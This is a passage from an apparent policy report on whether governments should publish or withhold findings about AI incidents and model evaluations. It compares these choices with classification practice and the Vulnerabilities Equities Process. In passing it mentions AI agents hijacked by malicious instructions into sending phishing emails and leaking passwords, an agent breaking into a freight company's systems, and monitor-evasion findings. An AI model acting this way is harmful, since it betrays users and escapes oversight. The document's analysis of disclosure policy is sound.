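A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, knowing that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone had a design. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public, since an attacker must otherwise choose where to look among a great many of them. Biologists faced the same problem in their long dispute over whether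 to publish experiments on dangerous viruses.

Most of the detail that attackers could exploit is a data hazard. Idea and attention hazards are a bigger problem for public oversight because they can be reasons to keep even the basic facts secret. Before December 2026, a foreign code-breaking agency might have thought that using AI on the mathematics of encryption was a poor use of expensive computers. It would have learned from the government's announcement on December 2 that American AI companies had made discoveries of this kind, and the joint statement three days later identified two of them. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work. On this view, defenders gained time for as long as nobody knew there was anything to find.

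That reasoning holds only while the idea is secret and defenders are using the time. By late November, both conditions were in doubt. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of rumours that models were close to settling a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Officials and companies then issued warnings that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin plunged. Anyone interested in breaking codes had already heard the idea, while the people responsible for ordinary systems still lacked a clear account of it.

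Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objected to slowing the research itself. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that testing cryptography to its limits makes it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found the weaknesses separately, which supports her view. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy could give defenders months in this case, but probably not the years that a full migration may take.

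Publishing an idea can also help defenders more than attackers. News of the agents' message board on the German wiki soon led volunteers to more affected sites. A future agent might learn the trick from the coverage, but the people who ran those sites could not have looked for agents they did not know existed.

### What each argument covers

None of the five arguments is a general reason to withhold a whole report. They overlap most on exploitable details, and they are strong reasons to withhold those details until someone has fixed the flaw or replaced the test. An agency could justify hiding that an incident happened at all only in an unusual case, such as one involving a secret source or a truly new idea.

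The main disagreement is over publishing findings about what caused an incident. Other developers could learn from a finding such as "The alarm went to a mailbox that nobody read", and an attacker could do little with it once the developer had fixed the problem. "The monitor does not notice this type of message" also describes a cause, but it is close to an instruction for evading the monitor. Someone has to read each finding and decide whether it would help an attacker.

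| Reason for withholding | Basic facts | Causal findings | Exploitable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could repeat the method | Rarely covered | Covered if the cause points to a weakness that is still open | Covered until defenders have had time to repair it; longer if stolen data stays vulnerable |
| Rivals could prepare for a test | Not covered | Covered where the cause reveals how a monitor works | Covered while the test is in use |
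| Disclosure could expose a source or spoil an investigation | Covered if only the source could have revealed the incident | Sometimes covered, usually for a limited time | Covered while the source or investigation is active |
| Companies may be more candid in confidence | Names covered for near misses, but not for serious harm | Publishable once names are removed | Not directly covered |
| The finding is a dangerous discovery | Covered only while the idea itself is new and secret | Covered if the explanation reveals the idea | Covered, possibly for many years |

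## What is lost when a finding is kept secret?

An official who withholds a finding can usually picture the attacker who might have used it, but has more trouble picturing the people who would have put it to good use. The 9/11 Commission blamed this partly on the need-to-know rule, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. No other agency asked for it, though any that did could have had it.

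### Developers and victims who could have acted

AI developers hire the same outside evaluators and build on much of the same free software, so a fault at one company may well exist at another. Irregular's badly chosen company name, for example, caused trouble for several of its customers. In the freight company case, a second developer might also be sending its weekend alarms to a mailbox that nobody reads. It could fix this in an afternoon if it saw the finding, but it cannot ask for a report it does not know exists. The six large companies that have agreed to share safety information might hear about the finding privately, but a smaller developer would not.

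The owner of an affected system can start responding with much less information. If it knows roughly when the agent arrived and where the traffic came from, it can search its logs, reset passwords and warn its customers. It has to search quickly, because many organisations delete their logs after a few weeks or months. Australia's government heard in September about an intrusion in June, and a small firm told that late might have had no logs left from the time of the intrusion.

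Businesses that build products on someone else's model also need warnings. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (June 2026) pointed out that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not learn the results of the government's classified benchmark. They would have to defend their networks against models without the NSA's measurements of what those models can do.

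### What outsiders could do with CAISI's reports

When a finding is kept secret, researchers lose the chance to find mistakes in the analysis. CAISI's public evaluations give a good idea of how useful that chance is. They cover what models can do rather than incidents, but they involve the same kind of technical judgement.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. A company would want to know about this risk before choosing a model to read its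 staff's email.

CAISI (2026) corrected a developer's own account of its model when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks, and CAISI's included two whose questions were not public.

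CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability and a better chance at easier tasks. On the scale CAISI published, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

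Because CAISI published this method, critics can argue with it. The method gave equal weight to five subjects. DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test but far behind in hacking, where it scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Someone who wanted a model for mathematics could reasonably conclude that the eight-month gap hardly mattered to them. CAISI also disclosed that it had estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks. An official who read "eight months behind" in a secret report might never learn how the subjects were weighted or that the hacking score was an estimate.

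In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd said that CAISI's research on frontier AI models let developers, researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that it helped people who design benchmarks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He did not name a company that had changed its plans because of a report, so it is hard to say how much difference the reports made.

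Budd was responding to news that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The pause was narrower than some later press reports suggested. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes assessments of three more Chinese models after June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). CAISI's earlier reports had also been mainly about Chinese models, so the main loss was probably the reports it might have written on new American models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had published the results of pre-release tests of American models that it ran with its British counterpart.

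The reports that did appear weaken one argument for the pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* story, says the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, gives Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking benchmarks for comparison, which nobody could use to break into a network. The same report says GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building a working attack. This is useful for defenders to know, and an attacker could learn most of it by using the model for a few minutes.

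Publication also lets readers catch small errors. The CAISI report dated July 8 gives the developer's market value as of July 17, so either one of the dates is wrong or someone revised the report later. This discrepancy is harmless, but a wrong date in an incident timeline could hide how long a company had known about a breach.

### Legislators, courts and allies

Legislators have to decide whether a problem is common or serious enough to need a law, and then persuade a majority with evidence they can cite. Budd, a member of the President's party, began his letter by referring to "reports" about CAISI, which suggests that he learned about the pause from the press. California's legislators wrote SB 53 before the incidents of 2026, and its thresholds probably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. If the details of that breach had stayed secret, legislators elsewhere would have had less reason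 to notice the gap.

Secrecy can also stop an argument that has already begun. In a 2004 hearing, published as *Too Many Secrets* (House Committee on Government Reform, 2005), two Democratic members described trying to publicise an internal Pentagon report critical of a planned missile defence system. They said the Pentagon withheld the report from Congress for eight months and then classified its 50 recommendations, although the report had already circulated. Two members wrote to the defence secretary in March to object and had received no answer by the hearing in late August. The Pentagon official responsible for security policy testified that she had heard of the case only the day before.

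Courts need causal findings to decide who was at fault, and secrecy can keep those findings from them. The best-known American example is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilian engineers sued after a bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, even to the judge, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. One engineer's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. The families had gone without their best evidence of negligence for half a century, but an appeals court later ruled that the Air Force had not defrauded the court, so their case was not reopened.

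Something similar could happen to the freight company. Its insurer would pay for the damage and then try to recover the money from the developer, relying mainly on the unread mailbox as evidence. Insurers also need to know how often such failures happen and why. Otherwise they have to guess what to charge, and a cautious insurer may refuse to cover damage by AI agents at all. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, asked whether a developer that makes a false safety claim could still be held liable if the government had approved its model. Approval would not automatically excuse the developer, but if the government's review were secret, a court could not give the approval the right weight because it would not know what had been tested.

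Allied governments have their own networks to protect. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly was summarising a *Politico* report in which a senior American official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. The White House was asking for a delay, and cooperation had not ended. In July, the two governments' institutes had published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models.

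That joint work also benefits the United States, because a second team may notice what the first one missed. British testers who must wait for a model cannot point out a flaw in the American review before the developer acts on that review. If the model goes on sale in both countries on the same day, Britain has had less time to prepare.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

Some of these losses are worth accepting to protect a source or conceal an unrepaired flaw, but they serve no purpose when the information did not need protection. People who have run the American classification system have said for decades that it often classifies information unnecessarily.

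In 1997, the Moynihan Commission, a government commission on secrecy led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, concluded in the *Rethinking Classification* chapter of its report that the government still classified more than national security required, even though the number of new decisions had fallen to its lowest since counting began in 1979. The commission thought the cause was mostly habit, because staff tended to classify by rote and gave less weight to the costs of classifying a document than to the benefits. It also warned that overclassification weakens protection for the secrets that matter, since people stop taking the markings seriously.

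The 9/11 Commission found a similar imbalance in 2004. Officials risk prosecution or losing their jobs if they share too much, but nobody punishes them for sharing too little. This can have practical effects. Fox News' *US handling state secrets causing great harm national security report finds* described a study, based on interviews with current and former officials, that found military units often used commercial satellite pictures because they could not access the government's own.

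The evidence on how much is overclassified is far weaker. In 2004 Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for security policy, estimated that 50% of classified information was improperly classified. William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, thought it might be a little more than half, according to Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004). Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reports that Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said half of the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be classified. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, quotes an estimate by Rodney McDaniel, a senior national security official under President Reagan, that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. The chairman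 of the 2004 hearing said that some people put overclassification as low as about 10%.

These estimates are all impressions. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of classified documents and had independent experts check them, and the estimates may not measure the same thing. A document can be secret when it should be public, marked Top Secret when it should be Confidential, or classified in full when only one page needs to be. The agreement around 50% is weaker evidence than it seems, because people without data often guess one half. Kean did base his figure on documents he had read, but they concerned one subject.

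Appeal results are a poor guide to new findings about AI. Leonard told the 2004 hearing that the interagency appeals panel overruled agencies, fully or partly, in around 60% of cases. *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* used a figure of 50% for overturned decisions as a rough guide to the whole system. But people appeal when they think they can win. Leonard also said that most users of the panel were historical researchers, and a document that deserved protection in 1965 may not deserve it 40 years later.

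More recent official statements give no numbers. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, recounted a discussion of how "chronic overclassification" slows the sharing of intelligence in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*, published in May 2026. The board's example was a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting on al-Qaeda in the three years before the September 2001 attacks, which was still secret against the wishes of the 9/11 Commission. The government released the records only after the board wrote to President Trump in June 2026. The board's chairman, Mark Angelson, had said in January that "the system is badly broken", according to ClearanceJobs.

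The best reason to believe that overclassification is common is that even people responsible for classification say so, though they had good reason to defend their record. Their evidence does not establish what share of classified material is overclassified, and none of it concerns AI. But the incentives they describe would apply equally to an analyst writing up an AI incident.

### Is it enough to brief Congress and the companies?

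Briefing members of Congress in private is a limited substitute for publishing a finding, because very few members are told and the rules keep them from doing much with what they hear. Those few can still ask hard questions, and Congress controls agencies' budgets.

There is not yet a general duty to brief Congress about AI incidents. Hickok noted that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act would inform ten leaders. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, but the 9/11 Commission judged in 2004 that they lacked the power and sustained expertise to do their job, and that few members of Congress understood the technologies involved. AI has probably made this lack of understanding worse.

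Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because they hold elected office, but their staff do. Intelligence committee aides have them, but House members' personal aides have generally not been eligible for the extra access that the most sensitive intelligence requires. A member might therefore have to judge an explanation of why a monitoring system failed without the adviser who would normally read it first, and could not call a university expert to check it. If the briefing is wrong or one-sided, only the people who gave it are likely to know. At the 2004 hearing, Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic representative, complained that officials had used secret briefings to feed Congress misinformation and win its support.

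A House member who learns of an alarming classified finding cannot freely disclose it. Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes a formal process through which the House intelligence committee can release information. If the President objects that security outweighs the public interest, the committee can vote to refer the question to the full House. If the House does not agree to the release, the matter returns to the committee. A member could still disclose the information on the House floor, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but the House could punish the member for breaking its rules.

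Congress can also pass a law ordering a declassification review, as it did in 2022 for intelligence about the September 11 attacks. That law told officials only to declassify "appropriately", which left them to judge what that meant. Passing such a law also requires majorities in both chambers to know enough about a secret to want it released. That is plausible for a famous attack 20 years earlier, but much less so for a recent AI incident that only a few members have heard of.

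Classified briefings leave out most companies. Before the White House presented its testing framework in August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the meeting would have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they had not seen. Even in a briefed company, an engineer without a clearance may be unable to read the finding and learn what to repair. The developer's interests also differ from those of its customers and victims. In the freight company case, the developer could receive a full briefing on its own failure and have strong reasons not to disclose it.

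### Is there much to hide?

The opposite reply is that outsiders lose little because the secrets are dull. This has some merit. The chairman of the 2004 hearing complained that officials had classified a former dictator's taste in cocktails and a joke about a plot against Santa Claus. If the government's definition of a covered frontier model is as vague as one of Axios' sources suggested, publishing it would teach researchers almost nothing about AI. The public also learned a great deal in 2026 from companies and volunteer investigators, despite what stayed hidden.

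But if a finding is trivial, keeping it secret protects nothing, so officials might as well publish it. Dull information can also be useful. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach make dull reading, but they were among the most useful findings about it. The report in the *Reynolds* case was largely about aircraft maintenance, which was exactly the information the widows needed.

The claim that secret findings are trivial is probably false for some of them. If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, the reasons for rejecting them are not trivial. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret file contains anything important.

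### Secret approvals and secret refusals

When the government approves a model in secret, people who distrust the company or the administration can suspect favouritism. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that outsiders might attribute an approval to cronyism, political standing or evaluators willing to overlook a serious flaw. Officials who had done their work honestly would struggle to prove it without publishing anything.

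Refusals raise the same suspicion, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June showed. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared users could get around the safeguards on one of the models, but that few specifics were known. Earlier in the year, according to Gizmodo, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The safety concern may have been genuine, but anyone who thought the government was punishing Anthropic could point to that dispute, and no test result had been published that could contradict them.

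A refusal is also hard to contest. To show that officials misapplied a standard, a company needs to know what the standard was and how its rivals scored. It could sue, but Leonard told the 2004 hearing that courts almost always defer to the executive branch over classified information. Customers who lose access to a model are in an even worse position. Hickok expects few foreign businesses to rely heavily on American models that they could suddenly lose, and few foreign governments to trust the NSA's assurance that a model is safe.

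Neither Londoño nor Hickok offers survey evidence that secret testing has reduced public trust, and publishing results does not guarantee trust. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared that "American AI dominates", which gave readers little reason to see the centre as neutral. But anyone who doubted him could look up the scores. Londoño and Hickok object to the same thing, although one is a libertarian wary of regulation and the other advocates stronger public standards. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but objects to hiding the definitions and criteria.

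He goes too far, though, in arguing that a framework that leaves so many questions open is worse than none. If government testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the model's users are safer even if they never hear about it. But they can't tell whether this happened, or whether the testers found nothing, or found the flaw and approved the model anyway.

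## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a software flaw?

Since 2010, US government rules have required officials to use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. An agency that discovers a zero-day can tell the maker, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Telling the maker protects everyone who runs the software, including the agency's targets. "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.

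Before that, the NSA's director decided alone. Jason Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016) explains that this once caused little trouble because the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so breaking it put no American company at risk. Now a flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry may also leave an American hospital open to attack, because both run the same software.

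Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that in the early years of the process only the NSA was reviewing flaws and other agencies were barely involved, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Officials kept the process classified until 2014, when they revealed it while denying a news report that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The first Trump administration published a revised charter for the process on November 15, 2017. Experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA hacking tools, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported.

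### From discovery to decision

Under the 2017 charter, an agency that finds a zero-day reports it to an executive secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation.

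If an agency objects, technical experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which has members from ten departments and agencies. Some, such as the CIA, mainly want to use flaws, while others, such as the Treasury and the Commerce Department, mainly want them fixed. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, wants both. The board normally meets once a month and tries to reach consensus, but a majority can decide. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result through the National Security Council.

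If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to withhold the flaw, it reviews the flaw again every year until officials disclose it, someone else makes it public or the maker fixes it. Evidence that criminals or foreign governments are already exploiting the flaw triggers a much faster review. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

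Suppose an NSA analyst finds the flaw in the freight company's software before the AI agent does. If another agency objects to the analyst's recommendation, the notice, replies and expert discussions can take 13 business days. The board may not meet for several weeks after that, and telling the software's maker can take another seven business days. This is reasonably quick for a committee of ten agencies, but slow compared with the few days attackers have recently needed to exploit a disclosed flaw.

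The charter lists four groups of considerations for the agencies to weigh:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether the maker can fix it and users will install the fix
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, and whether the agency has another way to get the same information
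- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw
- **International partnerships:** how foreign governments would react

These considerations have no fixed weights. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but the agencies decide what counts as overriding. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to judge this kind of risk. A maker may know its direct customers but not which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

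The NSA cannot decide a disputed case alone, but as secretariat it keeps the records of a process meant partly to restrain it. No company or member of the public sits on the board.

Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies buy hacking tools from private sellers, who may insist on a nondisclosure agreement so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The original rules exempted such purchases, along with flaws that foreign governments share under an agreement, though agencies had to report them to the board's chair. The 2017 charter still allows agreements like these to limit what the government can disclose. An agency can also avoid review by buying the use of a method without its technical details. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because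 it had not bought those details.

### What is known about the results

Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report on the process each year. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows were patched. Zetter reported in early 2025 that the director's office should have produced an appendix for every year since 2018 but had released only the one for fiscal year 2023.

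According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws that year. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time. The other ten had been reviewed in earlier years, so officials had initially withheld them and later changed their minds. The office could not report how many of the 39 had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

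The appendix leaves out the most important number, how many flaws the government kept. Officials had previously claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures imply about 32 submissions, of which the government withheld about three. This would fit Healey's estimate that the government keeps "probably only single digits" each year. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) reported that, at a conference in August 2016, he put the NSA's whole stock at dozens of flaws, while most of his audience had guessed hundreds.

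The ten older flaws make this harder to believe. An agency that withholds three flaws a year cannot keep releasing ten old ones a year for long. Either officials released unusually many old flaws in 2023, or they had withheld more flaws in earlier years, or the 90% includes flaws they disclosed only eventually. One year of data is not enough to tell which is true. None of these figures covers flaws exempt from review.

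An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, told Zetter that the public also does not know how often the agencies disagree, how often those that hack outvote those that defend, or how many decisions follow an appeal. Congress has written only the reporting duty into law. A president could replace the rest of the process, and Healey could "easily imagine" the Trump administration making secrecy the default. If intelligence agencies significantly changed how they choose which flaws to submit, they would have to tell the congressional committees within 30 days, but not the public.

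### EternalBlue

The best-known example of the harm that withholding a flaw can do is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. If so, the NSA first decided to keep the flaw secret when, by Daniel's account, the process for consulting other agencies was barely working.

| Date | Event |
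|---|---|
| August 13, 2016 | The Shadow Brokers announce that they have NSA hacking tools |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| April 14, 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12, 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| June 27, 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). The National Audit Office reported an estimate that more than 19,000 medical appointments were cancelled. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue along with other methods, did over $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

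The victims of WannaCry could have installed Microsoft's fix up to 59 days earlier, and many had not. Even if the NSA had told Microsoft sooner, not all of them would have been protected, since some organisations leave their systems unpatched for years. But many more computers would have had the fix if Microsoft had released it in 2012. Former officials told the *Post* that the tool had produced extraordinary intelligence, but outsiders cannot weigh that intelligence against the damage. The seven months between the Shadow Brokers' announcement and the fix are harder to defend, although the NSA may not have known immediately which tools the group had.

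Theft also differs from the other ways of losing a secret because one leak can expose a whole collection of flaws, however carefully the board considered each one.

### How likely is someone else to find the same flaw?

A foreign government or a criminal can also find a flaw independently. If others find it with probability *r* each year, the chance that they miss it for *t* years in a row is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, so the chance that someone has found it by then is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

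Two studies from 2017 give very different values for *r*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, estimated that others publicly disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year, and found that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year. The last row of the table uses an assumed, much higher rate to show its effect.

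| Yearly chance that others find the flaw | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 33% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 67% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 88% | 99% |

An agency that keeps a flaw secret for the average lifetime will probably remain the only one to know about it at RAND's rate, but probably not at the higher rates. The risk of rediscovery grows with the number of flaws the agency holds. If it holds 20 unrelated flaws, the chance that someone else finds at least one within a year is 69% at RAND's rate and 99% at the 20% rate.

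The studies differ mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 working exploits that a private group had developed over 14 years. The exploits relied on flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep, so those flaws may have been harder than usual to find. The study also counted a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. If Chinese intelligence had quietly found the same flaw, the study would have counted it as still secret, so 5.7% probably underestimates how often someone else finds a flaw.

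Herr and colleagues studied more than 4,300 flaws reported in products such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. Many researchers search this software with similar tools, often for a cash reward, so they tend to find the same flaws. Other people reported about 14% of the Android flaws again within 60 days and about 21% within 120 days. If duplicate reports are most common soon after the first discovery, applying a 20% rate for seven years exaggerates the long-run danger.

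The formula is too simple, because flaws evidently disappear for reasons other than disclosure by others. If such disclosure, at 5.7% a year, were the only cause, the average flaw would last about 17 years, not 6.9. Zetter points out that software makers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they release a new version. A withheld flaw can therefore become useless to the NSA without anyone having discovered it.

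The figures also do not distinguish between kinds of finders. A researcher who reports the flaw protects the public but deprives the NSA of a tool, while a criminal may use the flaw to attack a hospital. The board should care mostly about the chance that a criminal finds it, which neither study measured.

### What AI has done to the odds

AI models found a very large number of software flaws in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly disclosed that year by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release. ProPublica, in a story republished by Techdirt, described a Microsoft presentation showing that Anthropic's Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in April in Microsoft's collaboration software SharePoint alone. A Microsoft manager said that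 Mythos was finding bugs faster than engineers could fix them.

Both studies of rediscovery used data from before this change, so their rates are probably too low now. When several organisations point similar models at the same code, they should often find the same flaws. The two companies that found weaknesses in encryption in 2026 did so separately. Attackers also have similar tools. Google (2026) told a House committee in June that it had caught a criminal who used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Robert Joyce, who presented the 2017 charter as a White House official and later worked at the NSA, predicted in April that adversaries would match Mythos's abilities within about six to 18 months (Joyce 2026, in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*). By the summer, a researcher had found new flaws using Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond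 Model Restrictions*.

AI also shortens the time a withheld flaw stays useful. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and Schneier noted that attackers will never be able to use them again. If the NSA was holding any of those flaws, it can no longer use them either. The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that if software companies search their own code continuously, governments may run short of flaws to exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*).

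So keeping a typical flaw has become riskier and less rewarding, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But a flaw that remains after every major company has scanned the code with its best model may be unusually hard to find, so its own rediscovery rate could be low even though the average has risen. An agency would also value it more because fewer alternatives remain. Software makers are also overloaded. If the NSA reports a flaw to a company with hundreds of others waiting, the fix may take months, and the agency has given up its tool without protecting anyone in the meantime. This delay is a much stronger reason to mark the most dangerous reports as urgent than to stay silent.

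Agencies no longer have to rely on estimates from 2017. Before voting to keep a flaw secret, the board could ask testers to run several widely available models on the software and see whether any of them finds the flaw. If one does, a foreign government can probably find it too. A failed search would be weaker evidence that the flaw will stay hidden, because next month's models may succeed.

The number of flaws could overwhelm the board. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one browser, about seven times as many as the government disclosed through the process in all of 2023. If the NSA searched software used abroad with a similar model, ten agencies could not discuss every result separately. They would need general rules, such as automatic disclosure of anything a public model can find. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) likewise argues that the large number of flaws discovered by AI means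 the government must change how it decides which ones to retain.

### The new clearinghouse

The government has responded mainly by building a faster way to handle flaws that it and others want fixed. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws and work on fixes, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes are most urgent.

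The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch in July under the name Gold Eagle and said that it was already receiving reports. Reports go into VINCE, an existing platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Analysts there can then begin coordinated disclosure, which means first telling whoever can fix a flaw and publishing it later. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes and that companies must report an active attack elsewhere. A developer whose agent broke into a freight company could send Gold Eagle the software flaw the agent used, but the clearinghouse is not the place to report the break-in.

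Security specialists disagreed about the clearinghouse's value. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that private companies were already doing the job well and that CISA, which was responsible for it, needed its staff back. Moussouris thought the clearinghouse could do real good by checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the analysts had enough funding, and she warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target for adversaries". EternalBlue lends some support to her warning, since the NSA could not keep its own collection safe.

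Much about the secrecy rules is unsettled. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not explain how long findings would stay with participants, what would eventually become public, or whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. The order and the announcement also do not mention the VEP, although the clearinghouse can discover flaws as well as receive them, and a flaw that government staff discover would normally go to the board. It is also unclear whether the NSA may use a flaw against foreign targets while the maker is working on a fix, which a company would want to know when deciding whether to report one.

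### What carries over to AI incidents

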